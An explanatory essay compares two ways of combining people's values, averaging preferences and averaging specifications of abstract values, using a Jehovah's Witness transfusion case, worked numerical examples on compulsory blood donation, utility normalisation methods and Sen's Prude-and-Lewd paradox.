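# How to combine people's values: averaging preferences or averaging specifications of abstract values

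## The two methods and the words they need

The best-known way to turn many people's differing values into one judgement about what to do is to average their preferences. This means finding out how strongly each person wants each option, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The moral theory based on this method is called preference utilitarianism. A less familiar method starts from values that nearly everyone accepts in the abstract, such as bodily autonomy or saving lives. Each person says what those values require and how much each one matters. The method then combines the answers value by value and uses the result to decide the case.

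A patient's refusal of blood shows the difference. In June 2018 a hospital in Soria, Spain, admitted Ms Pindo Mulla with serious internal bleeding. She was a Jehovah's Witness and had refused any transfusion in writing the year before, even if her life was in danger. In Soria she signed another refusal. The next day an ambulance took her to a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without transfusions. Doctors there contacted a duty judge, who knew neither her name nor her precise wishes and authorised whatever would save her. Surgeons gave her three transfusions. She was conscious on the way to the operating theatre, but nobody told her about the transfusions, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy recounts in *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights seeks to...* The European Court of Human Rights, in *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), found that Spain had violated her right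 to respect for private life because the judge had decided without essential information about her documented wishes. The court did not dispute that the doctors had saved her life.

We could ask the public two questions about a patient in her position. The first is whether they would prefer the doctors to honour the refusal or give the blood. The second is what bodily autonomy requires in this case. A man who badly wants the patient to live may prefer that the doctors give the blood, but also say that autonomy requires them to honour the refusal. These answers are consistent, because autonomy is only one of the things he cares about.

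Surveys do not always keep the questions apart. Pew Research Center (2013) asked American adults whether doctors should sometimes let a patient die or should do everything possible to save life in all circumstances. About two in three chose "sometimes", and 31% chose "always", up from 15% in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More think doctors should try to extend lives, no matter how painful*. That wording elicits a preference about policy and does not specify whether the patient has refused treatment. Someone who chose "always" may think that autonomy never covers refusing life-saving treatment, or may think that it does but that life matters more.

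### Five terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Someone who thinks about the patient, her family and the surgeons, and still wants the surgeons to withhold the blood, prefers that option, whatever their mix of reasons.

A *utility* is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option. Economists often derive utilities from choices under risk. The economist John Harsanyi gives an example in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). A man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. At those odds, the purchase makes sense only if winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price.

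An *abstract value* is a general consideration that many people accept but that does not by itself settle cases. One example is bodily autonomy, a person's say over what happens to her own body. A *specification* is a person's account of what such a value requires, permits or forbids in particular circumstances. The philosopher Henry Richardson made the term familiar in ethics with his method for settling conflicts between principles by making them more specific. The judgment in Ms Pindo Mulla's case contains a fairly detailed specification of autonomy. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. If doctors in an emergency have reasonable grounds to doubt that the refusal is free, informed and current, they must make reasonable efforts to find out what she wants. If they cannot find out, they may treat her while still respecting her autonomy.

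A *weight* is how much importance a person gives one abstract value relative to the others. In an earlier case about Jehovah's Witnesses, the same court cited national rulings that the public interest in protecting patients' lives was very strong and that the interest in patient autonomy was even stronger. Those rulings compare the two values but don't specify in detail what either one requires.

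Weight and specification are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In January 1990, New York's Court of Appeals ruled that the state could not compel a parent to accept treatment, even where the parent's death would harm a child. Lower courts had previously accepted the child's interests as a reason to force treatment, as the Center for Practical Bioethics notes in *The Case of Jehovah's Witness*. Those courts may have thought that autonomy doesn't cover a refusal that orphans a child, or that it does but the child's interests outweigh it. Both views lead to the same outcome, so anyone who wants to average specifications has to ask for weights and specifications separately.

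### Preference utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that one should do whatever brings about the most good. For Jeremy Bentham, who founded the doctrine in the eighteenth century, a person's good was the surplus of pleasure over pain, a view called hedonism. Many later utilitarians replaced pleasure with preference, holding that a person is better off in one situation than in another exactly when she prefers the first. The two views can disagree because satisfying a preference need not produce a feeling of satisfaction. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, gives the case of a parent who wants his children to prosper after his death. If they do, his preference is satisfied, but he feels nothing. In Ms Pindo Mulla's case, a hedonist would estimate the pleasure and pain in the years that a transfusion gave her, including her distress at having received it. A preference utilitarian would take her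 refusal as the best guide to what is good for her.

Harsanyi gave the theory its standard modern form. To judge between two societies morally, he argued, a person should choose as if she had an equal chance of landing in any social position in either. A rational chooser then maximises her expected utility, which for a society of n people with utilities U₁ to Uₙ is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

the mean utility. (He also proved a theorem that reaches a weighted sum of utilities from axioms about rationality and unanimity.) What goes into the sum is each person's own preferences, because in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi called this principle preference autonomy.

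He then counted only the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm mind, which other writers call idealised preferences. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if the person would still have them under those conditions.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare arrived at a similar view from the logic of moral language. A moral judgement is universal, so whoever makes one must accept it for every role in the situation. Hare's judge therefore imagines being each affected person in turn, with that person's desires in place of his own, and gives equal weight to equal interests. Hare counts moral and religious ideals among the desires, and in the decision "it makes no difference who has the ideal". Harsanyi includes only personal preferences in the sum. He leaves out moral preferences, which a person forms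 by taking up an impartial standpoint and which are supposed to be the result of the sum. If a respondent who tells a pollster "give the blood" is reporting a moral opinion, Hare would count it as a desire, while Harsanyi would exclude it.

Peter Singer, whom Hare influenced, was the theory's most prominent advocate for much of his career. He applied it to killing, arguing that killing a person thwarts many of their most central preferences. Critics replied that this favours beings who can think about their future over infants and some animals, who cannot.

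Much of preference utilitarianism's appeal is that it doesn't favor one way of life over another. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) lists cases where people want something other than their own happiness, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks and a person who declines a machine that would give him lifelong bliss. The theory accepts both preferences. Tomasik also treats it as a way to settle moral disagreement. He imagines a universe with two inhabitants, Chris, who believes he has a duty to build domino towers, and Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent them. If Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly, it gets twice the consideration, and no towers are built, without anyone having to decide whose belief is right.

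That deference is limited if preferences are idealised. A surgeon who thinks Ms Pindo Mulla's religion rests on a factual error could say that she would accept a transfusion if she were fully informed, and that this is her true preference. The surgeon could cite Harsanyi's test, which excludes preferences that depend on erroneous factual beliefs. Tomasik concedes that different procedures for idealising preferences may give significantly different results.

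Preferences show which option a person ranks higher, and choices under risk show how much higher by that person's own measure, but neither puts two people on a common scale. Broome reports that this point alone has led many economists to abandon utilitarianism and keep only the Pareto principle, on which an option is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Harsanyi answered that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when a family decides who most needs the last of the food on a trip. He said they do this by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that human reactions are otherwise much alike. He admitted that no observation could verify this assumption, but thought it no worse than assuming that other people have feelings at all.

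### One concept, many conceptions

The rival method depends on a distinction from political philosophy between a concept and the different conceptions of it. In *Justice as Fairness*, a chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls observed that people who disagree about the principles of justice may still share a concept of it. They can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. Each answer belongs to a different *conception* of justice. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Justice, concept of*, find the idea already in Rawls's early work, and Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2004) traces it to a 1956 paper by the philosopher W. B. Gallie.

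Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction to equality. In his lecture *Do Values Conflict*, he says that government must treat everyone subject to it with equal concern, then asks whether a government that allows poverty does so. According to an essay on Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, even a conservative who thinks all economic regulation is immoral will claim to treat everyone equally, since everyone gets the same rights. A conception in this sense is a general theory of a value, and a specification is what that theory implies in particular circumstances.

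Rawls and Dworkin each argued for the conception he thought best, and neither proposed averaging. Dworkin's later view is awkward for the method. According to the review of *Justice for Hedgehogs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that values, properly understood, support each other and do not conflict. If he was right, a good enough set of specifications would leave little need for weights.

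The distinction shows that averaging specifications presupposes that people are talking about the same thing. Legal Theory Blog contrasts two people who disagree about what is good with two people who use the word "cause", one for legal cause and the other for cause in fact. The second pair are using one word for two concepts, so an average of their answers would be meaningless. Gallie believed that some moral concepts are "essentially contested", so that people will never agree on the criteria for applying them. For such a concept, an average can only be a compromise. If a concept is merely contested, as Rawls thought justice might be, the average might also roughly indicate what people would eventually agree on.

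One reason to prefer this method is that people often agree on values even when they disagree about cases. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Ontario courts held that a doctor was bound by a card refusing blood, which he knew his injured patient, a Jehovah's Witness, was carrying. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *In re T (Adult Refusal of Medical Treatment)*, England's Court of Appeal affirmed every adult's right in principle to refuse treatment, but found a transfusion lawful because the patient had not been fit to decide and her mother had unduly influenced her. The medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson writes that adults with capacity may refuse blood, but that one country might let young people do so from 16 or 17 and another from 18. These examples are weak evidence about how far the public agrees, because judges and ethicists share a professional training.

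The other reason is that the new method can protect one person from many people's mild preferences. Suppose five people assign utilities to a patient's refusal of blood, with positive numbers favouring honouring the refusal and negative numbers favouring giving the blood. The patient is at +10, a friend at +1, two nurses at −1 each and a brother at −2. The total is +7, so the refusal is honoured. Adding twenty onlookers at −1 each lowers the total to −13, though none of them cares very much. If we instead ask all twenty-five what bodily autonomy requires when a competent adult refuses blood, many of the onlookers may well answer that the doctors must stop. If they also give autonomy enough weight, their mild preferences won't override the patient's refusal. But if the onlookers specify autonomy narrowly, or rank it far below saving life, they will override her under the new method too.

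Preference utilitarians have replies. Hare argued that a sadist's victim will normally suffer more than the sadist enjoys, and he thought it illegitimate to test a theory on far-fetched cases. Harsanyi held that a society is better off if people follow firm rules about rights, rather than breaking them whenever doing so would increase total utility in a particular case.

### What goes in, and how to combine it

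In both methods, "average" can mean the arithmetic mean, the median (the middle answer when all are in order) or a blend that the parties negotiate. Suppose the five people above, before the onlookers arrive, also name the age from which a patient's refusal should bind doctors: 14, 16, 16, 18 and 21.

| Formula | Preferences about the refusal | Specifications of the age |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.4: honour it | 17 |
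| Median | −1: give the blood | 16 |
| Negotiated blend | For example, honour it once a second doctor has confirmed it | For example, 16, with a judge's review until 18 |

Using the median instead of the mean is enough to reverse the verdict in the middle column. When an odd number of people each favour one of two options, the median always matches the majority's choice, so the patient's +10 counts no more than a +1 would. In the right-hand column, one person can shift the mean by exaggerating. If the person who said 21 says 31 instead, the mean rises to 19 while the median stays at 16. Many specifications, such as whether a refusal must be in writing, are not numbers and have no mean, so people have to settle them by vote or negotiation.

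The choice of inputs is thus separate from the choice of formula. Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism in this way. They call the claim that only people's welfare matters in judging a state of affairs *welfarism*, and the instruction to add the welfare up *sum-ranking*. The priority view, which Broome describes, keeps the inputs but changes the formula. It replaces the total g₁ + g₂ + … of people's wellbeing with f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …, where f rises ever more slowly, so that a gain to someone badly off counts for more. The objection that utilitarians ignore inequality is about the formula, so averaging specifications would not answer it. Sen and Williams also object that utilitarians see persons only as the sites of their utilities, much as someone studying national petrol consumption sees individual petrol tanks. That objection concerns the inputs as well as the formula.

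The two methods can give different results even when both use the mean. Suppose for simplicity that a person's utility for an option is a sum over values of weight times score, where the score is how strongly the value, as that person specifies it, favours the option. Averaging preferences takes the mean of those products. Averaging specifications takes the mean weight and the mean score for each value and then multiplies them. For each value, the results differ by the covariance of weight and score, which measures how much high weights tend to go with high scores. Take autonomy, and suppose the option is honouring the refusal. One person gives autonomy a weight of 0.9 and thinks it requires doctors to honour the refusal (+1). Another gives it a weight of 0.1 and thinks a refusal under religious pressure is not autonomous, so that autonomy favours the transfusion (−1). The products are 0.9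 and −0.1, so averaging preferences gives 0.4 in favour of honouring the refusal. The mean weight is 0.5 and the mean score is 0, so averaging specifications gives 0, because it counts both people's readings of autonomy equally even though the second person hardly cares about autonomy.

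## A worked example: compulsory blood donation

The two methods gave results of different strength, 0.4 and 0, for one value and two people. They can give opposite verdicts when there is a second value and a third person. The case below illustrates this, using invented people and numbers.

A health ministry is considering a law that would make every healthy adult give blood. Ana, Ben and Carla compare the law with leaving donation voluntary, and they care about only two values, bodily autonomy and saving lives. Each divides one unit of weight between the two values. Ana puts 0.8 on autonomy, while Ben and Carla each put 0.3 on it.

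They also score how good or bad the law would be for each value, from −1 to +1. Ana thinks taking blood from someone who objects is about as bad for autonomy as anything the state could do, so she scores the law −1 for autonomy. Ben and Carla see giving up an hour and being pricked with a needle as a small imposition, like jury service, and score it −0.1. All three accept the same forecast of lives saved and score that effect +0.45.

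| | Weight on autonomy | Change in autonomy | Weight on saving lives | Change in saving lives | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | +0.45 | −0.71 |
| Ben | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.285 |
| Carla | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.45 | +0.285 |
| Mean | 0.467 | −0.4 | 0.533 | +0.45 | −0.047 |

Ana's overall preference is (0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × 0.45) = −0.71, so she is strongly against the law. Ben's and Carla's preferences are each (0.3 × −0.1) + (0.7 × 0.45) = +0.285, so they are mildly in favour. The mean of the three preferences is −0.047, so a ministry that averages preferences rejects the law.

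A ministry that averages specifications works from the other entries in the bottom row and gets

(0.467 × −0.4) + (0.533 × 0.45) = −0.187 + 0.240 = +0.053,

so it accepts the law. (With medians in place of means, both methods would accept it.)

### Where the difference comes from

Take a single value, and write w for a person's weight on it and d for the change she thinks the law would make. Each person's w is the group's mean weight plus some deviation a, and each person's d is the mean change plus some deviation b. Multiplying the two gives

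w × d = (mean w × mean d) + (mean w × b) + (mean d × a) + (a × b).

Now average this over everyone. Deviations from a mean always average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish, leaving

mean of (w × d) = (mean w × mean d) + mean of (a × b).

The last term is the covariance of w and d across people. For autonomy, Ana's weight is 0.333 above the mean weight and her specification is 0.6 below the mean specification, so her product is −0.2. Ben and Carla are both 0.167 below the mean weight and 0.3 above the mean specification, so each of their products is −0.05. The average of the three products is −0.1. For saving lives, the covariance is zero because everyone gives the same specification. The total difference between the methods is therefore −0.1, which takes the result from +0.053 to −0.047.

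Ana cares most about autonomy and also interprets it most strictly. Averaging the weights and the specifications separately loses this connection. If Ana kept her strict interpretation but swapped weights with Ben, the mean weight would still be 0.467 and the mean change would still be −0.4, but nobody would feel as strongly about the law as Ana does now.

Suppose the ministry averages the specifications of autonomy but counts each person's in proportion to the weight she puts on autonomy. Ana then has 0.8 of the total weight of 1.4, the average specification drops from −0.4 to −0.614, and the result for the law goes back to −0.047. Averaging preferences thus amounts to giving people who care more about a value more say over what that value requires.

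It is debatable whether they should have more say. Ana may have thought harder about autonomy because it matters to her, in which case her reading deserves extra attention. But she may also have reached a strict reading because she dislikes the law. And if the question is what autonomy requires, caring about the answer is not evidence of being right. A preference utilitarian can reply that he is asking how much the law matters to Ana, not what autonomy requires, and that it matters to her a great deal.

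The two methods give the same number whenever the covariances add up to zero. This happens if everyone gives the same weights, if everyone gives the same specifications, or if weights and specifications vary independently. It can also happen by chance, when a negative covariance on one value cancels a positive one on another. The methods often reach the same verdict even when their numbers differ. For example, a covariance of −0.1 doesn't change the verdict on a law that scores +0.6.

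All of this assumes that people's preferences come only from the listed values, but real preferences have other sources too. Suppose that Ben is terrified of needles, and that this lowers his preference by 0.3. His preference is now −0.015, and the mean preference falls to −0.147. The result from averaging specifications is still +0.053, because Ben's fear doesn't change what he thinks autonomy requires or how much he thinks it matters. Some people will think the second method is right to leave out Ben's fear, and others will think the fear should count.

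### The same choice in group decision analysis

People who advise organisations on decisions faced this choice decades ago. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, breaks a decision into criteria and asks people to compare the criteria, and then the options under each criterion, two at a time. It uses the answers to calculate a score, called a priority, for each option. A group can combine its members' judgments on every comparison and then calculate one set of priorities, or each member can calculate priorities alone and the group can combine those. The first method resembles averaging specifications and the second resembles averaging preferences, although the usual mean in this field is geometric. In *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the analytic hierarchy process*, Forman and Peniwati (1998) discuss when to use each method.

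As in the 1996 conference version of their paper, Forman and Peniwati advise choosing the method according to the kind of group. If the members have set aside their own objectives for the good of an organisation, they should combine judgments, and the group then "becomes a new 'individual' and behaves like one". If they act in their own right and have different value systems, they should combine priorities. Forman and Peniwati know that combining judgments can overrule a preference that every member shares, but they say this is no objection in a group of the first kind.

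Ana, Ben and Carla look like a group of the second kind, for which the advice is to average preferences. A defender of the other method would say that citizens deciding on a law should act more like the first kind and pool their views on a common question. The advice doesn't settle this, because it applies only if the group already knows which kind it is.

### The list of values

The ministry's result of +0.053 also depends on how it wrote the questionnaire. Suppose the form had listed autonomy as two values, "control over one's own body" and "freedom from bodily intrusion". Suppose also that everyone had rated each one as they rated autonomy, and the ministry had rescaled the weights to sum to one.

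Ana's ratings are now 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. They add up to 1.8, so her two autonomy items together take 1.6/1.8, or 0.889, of her weight. For Ben and Carla the share rises from 0.3 to 0.6/1.3, or 0.462. The mean weight on autonomy goes from 0.467 to 0.604, and averaging specifications gives

(0.604 × −0.4) + (0.396 × 0.45) = −0.063.

The ministry now rejects the law, though nobody has changed their mind. If the form had split saving lives into "saving accident victims" and "saving surgical patients", the result would have been +0.161. A pollster can ask Ana how strongly she opposes the law without using a list of values, so averaging preferences avoids this problem unless someone computes the preferences from a similar questionnaire.

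A careful respondent would notice the overlap and put 0.4 on each half of autonomy, which would leave the result unchanged, but there is a fair amount of evidence that people don't do this. Presenting an attribute in more detail may increase its weight, an effect decision analysts call splitting bias (Hämäläinen and Alaja 2008, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*). Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, conjecture that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they see, then adjust towards their real views but stop too soon. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* identifies the normalisation of weights as another source of bias, so the rescaling adds to the problem.

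Much of this work is experimental, but *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examined real environmental and energy decisions and found that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights. It found no support for one suspected bias, a tendency to make weights too equal.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that the average weights of a large group in such studies do not describe how any individual behaves and tend to approach even weights. Their warning is about method in psychology, but it also matters for averaging specifications, which uses such averages. If the mean weights in a large population are nearly even, each value on the list gets about the same share, so whoever decides how many items stand for autonomy largely decides how much autonomy counts.

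The ministry could adopt a rule that two items count as one if everybody specifies them identically. This would catch the crude split above, but not "bodily autonomy" and "human dignity", which overlap a good deal without being the same.

### Comparing strength between people

Averaging preferences has a similar difficulty. The law harms Ana about two and a half times as much as it benefits Ben (0.71 against 0.285). List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, calls this an interpersonal comparison of utility units. The result depends on this comparison, because the ministry rejects the law only if Ana's loss is more than twice the gain to each of the others. If all of Ana's numbers were a fifth smaller, the law would narrowly pass.

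Nothing Ana does would reveal the change. The economist Lionel Robbins concluded in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". List accepts that the evidence doesn't settle such comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares them to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several incompatible schemes for translating a language can fit everything its speakers say and do, yet people still translate, because they follow long-standing conventions about which scheme to use. List argues that people can likewise settle on one way to compare utilities by making a moral assumption about which states of affairs should count as equal.

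One such assumption is that the distance from a person's worst option to her best is the same for everybody. Range normalisation applies it by setting each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. Adding the resulting utilities gives relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive it by adding one condition to Harsanyi's theorem: if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the two options are equally good. They measure strength on the 0-to-1 scale and say that this is a normative judgment. It treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. They quote Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this postulate rests "upon ethical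 principle rather than scientific demonstration".

Daniel Hausman defends the same scale without appealing to fairness. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he argues that if wellbeing is preference satisfaction, then two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, since neither has any preference satisfied. His scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than a less imaginative neighbour in the same circumstances. Hausman thinks this shows that wellbeing isn't preference satisfaction. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the scale itself fail.

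If the ministry applies range normalisation to just these two options, Ana's, Ben's and Carla's preferences each have strength 1. The law passes by two to one, as it would in a majority vote. Suppose an official then adds a third option, compulsory kidney donation, which all three rate at −1 on a scale where no compulsion is 0. Ana's range is 1, so her objection to the blood law has strength 0.71. Ben's and Carla's ranges both run from −1 to +0.285, so the strength of their support shrinks to 0.285/1.285, or 0.22 each. No compulsion now beats the blood law, even though nobody wants the option that was added. The result of averaging preferences can therefore depend on which options are listed, just as the result of averaging specifications depended on which values were listed. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence, on the ground that any evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option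 to another has to come from comparisons with further options.

The main alternative is variance normalisation. It rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, which measures how widely all the options are spread, not just the two extremes. With two options, both rules amount to a majority vote, but with more they can give different results. Suppose the ministry is considering two voluntary schemes and two compulsory ones, a yearly duty and a monthly duty. Ana cares only whether a scheme is voluntary or compulsory. Ben and Carla like the yearly duty best and the monthly duty least, and place both voluntary schemes halfway between.

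| Scheme | Ana | Ben and Carla, each | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, unpaid | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.83 |
| Voluntary, paid | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.83 |
| Compulsory, yearly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.66 |
| Compulsory, monthly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling everyone's utilities to equal ranges gives a three-way tie, but scaling them to equal variances makes the yearly duty win. Ana puts every option at one extreme or the other, so her utilities have a large variance for their range, and equalising variances shrinks them relative to Ben's and Carla's. In general, variance normalisation gives less weight than range normalisation to people like Ana, and more to people who put most options near the middle and only a few at the extremes.

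Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for normalising by variance. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the same mathematics applies to several people with different preferences. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second as those ten billion lives are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. They take this to show that range normalisation fails to give each theory an equal say.

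Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument, which treats a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. They measure the distance from that point to the nearest one at which she would be indifferent between all the options, and argue that people have the same influence if this distance is the same for everyone. With straight-line distance, this means equal variances. Measuring distance as the largest gap on any single option would instead give equal ranges. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, and they hold their conclusion tentatively.

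They also prefer to set the scale across all the decisions a person might face, rather than within each one. Ana could then have more at stake in blood donation than Ben does, and less in some other decision. This scale would also stop an official from swaying the vote by adding a kidney option. They concede that hardly anyone knows where a given option falls among all possible options.

Another approach is to compare people using a natural unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that each person can perceive, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. But this measures happiness rather than preferences, and Ana may oppose the law without expecting it to make her any less happy.

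The original example used none of these scales. It gave each person one unit of weight and put everyone's specifications on a range from −1 to +1. This is also a moral choice, although it looks neutral, because someone who cares intensely about both values gets no more weight than someone who barely cares about either. Ana's strict reading of autonomy still gives her extra influence over this law, which equalising ranges or variances would have removed. A ministry that normalised preferences within the two-option decision would have accepted the law under both methods, so the example would have shown no conflict between them.

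Averaging specifications also needs a common scale. If −1 means "the worst breach of autonomy I can think of", Ana's −1 and Ben's −0.1 may not measure the same thing. The ministry can reduce this problem by asking everyone to place the blood law between two fixed cases, such as a compulsory vaccination and the forced removal of a kidney. Fixed cases for the weights are harder to think of. Ana's 0.8 shows that autonomy matters four times as much to her as saving lives, but not whether either value matters more to her than it does to Ben.

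## Sen's paradox: preferences about how other people live

Ana, Ben and Carla were judging a law that would apply to their own bodies. People also have preferences about what others do with their bodies, and about what others read, wear and say. An average of people's preferences includes these too. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can bring even a very small amount of personal liberty into conflict with the Pareto principle.

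In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Prude doesn't want to read it, but he would find it even worse to think of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get even more pleasure from picturing Prude's shock at reading it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
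| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads" is better than "no one reads". Prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so "no one reads" is better than "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads". These judgements form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, one of the others is better.

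Sen proved that the problem is general. Take any rule that turns people's rankings into judgements about which options are better for society, and that never leaves society without a best option. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, it is better.
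- *Minimal liberty*: at least two people each have at least one pair of options that is theirs to settle, so that whichever of the pair they prefer is better for society.

The proof uses rankings that produce a circle. If both people settle the same pair, a circle arises whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share one option, the rankings of Prude and Lewd produce one. If one person settles x against y and the other settles z against w, a circle arises when the first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Then w is better than x because everyone prefers it, x is better than y because the first person prefers it, y is better than z because everyone prefers it, and z is better than w because the second person prefers it.

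Sen concluded that the Pareto principle cannot hold in every case, though he granted that it is hard to see how a community could reject what all its members prefer. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further, holding that people's rights come first and that society should rank only the options still open once people have exercised them. Howard Chang (2000), surveying the dispute in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports that others would give up some liberty instead.

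### What each method recommends

Give each man's best option a utility of 10, his middle option 5 and his worst option 0.

| | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Lewd | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Adding up preferences makes Prude read a book he doesn't want to read. If each man chooses for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. That outcome has the lowest total, and both men like it less than "Prude reads".

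As long as both scales run from 0 to 10, "Prude reads" has the highest total whatever the middle utilities are, because it is Lewd's best option and not Prude's worst. If Prude's utilities counted for more than twice as much as Lewd's, "no one reads" would have the highest total instead. No choice of scale would give "Lewd reads" the highest total, since both men prefer "Prude reads" to it.

Averaging specifications can favour "Lewd reads". Suppose a community asks its members what the freedom to read requires. Nearly everyone answers that adults should choose their own books, and gives this value a lot of weight. The community will then leave the choice to the two men, who will end up with an outcome they both like less than another they could have had.

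### The sleeper and his neighbours

Few people will be troubled by the case of Prude and Lewd, because both like the outcome fairly well when Prude reads. Sen's other example is a more serious objection to averaging preferences. He wrote that you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly even if most of the community is "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back.

Suppose a man values sleeping on his belly at 10 and each of his neighbours minds it by 1. Eleven neighbours are enough to outweigh him. If he cared a hundred times as much, it would take 1,001. However strongly he cares, enough neighbours with slight objections will outweigh him, just as the onlookers outweighed the patient in the earlier transfusion example. Equalising ranges within this one decision makes things worse for him, because everyone's preference then counts the same and two neighbours are enough.

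The same objection applies to malicious preferences, even when only two people are involved. Sen compares two ways in which a poor person might gain at a richer person's expense. In one, the government taxes the richer person and gives the money to the poorer. In the other, the government lets the poorer person torture the richer, and the poorer person enjoys it. If each person's utility is the same in both cases, anyone who judges by utilities alone must call the two cases equally good.

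Hare argued that real sadists and bigots don't gain enough to outweigh what their victims lose. Chang replies that with enough Nazis and few enough Jews, the Nazis' total gain could be greater even if no Nazi had fantastically strong desires. Harsanyi had made the same point about numbers. Chang also gives less extreme cases, such as laws on racial segregation or immigration, where the benefits and costs might be close and the satisfaction of prejudice could decide which is greater. One such case reached the US Supreme Court in 1984. A state had denied a divorced white mother custody of her child because she had married a Black man. The Court accepted that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

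Hare could still say that our intuitions about extreme cases are unreliable because we learned our moral principles for ordinary life. That may be true, but it doesn't show that these particular intuitions are wrong, and it doesn't help much with the custody case.

### Leaving some preferences out

Many utilitarians would rather change which preferences are included in the sum. Harsanyi left out malice and other antisocial preferences because he thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everybody, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. He still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community, but excluded that person's hostile preferences.

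Dworkin's exclusion is wider. He would count only *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and exclude *external* preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one.

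We can test both proposals on Prude and Lewd by splitting their utilities into parts. Prude starts at 10, loses 5 if he reads the book himself and loses 10 if Lewd reads it. Lewd starts at 0, gains 5 if he reads it himself and gains 10 if Prude reads it. These parts add up to the utilities in the earlier table. The totals depend on which parts we count.

| What counts | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
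|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Everything except Lewd's malice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only preferences about one's own reading | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Excluding Lewd's malice protects Prude from having to read the book, but it doesn't let Lewd read it. Prude's distress at Lewd reading the book may come from a sincere belief that it will harm Lewd, rather than from malice. The same goes for neighbours who object to someone sleeping on his belly because they think it is bad for the spine. Harsanyi's original exclusion therefore fails to protect people from those who mean well, and he later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.

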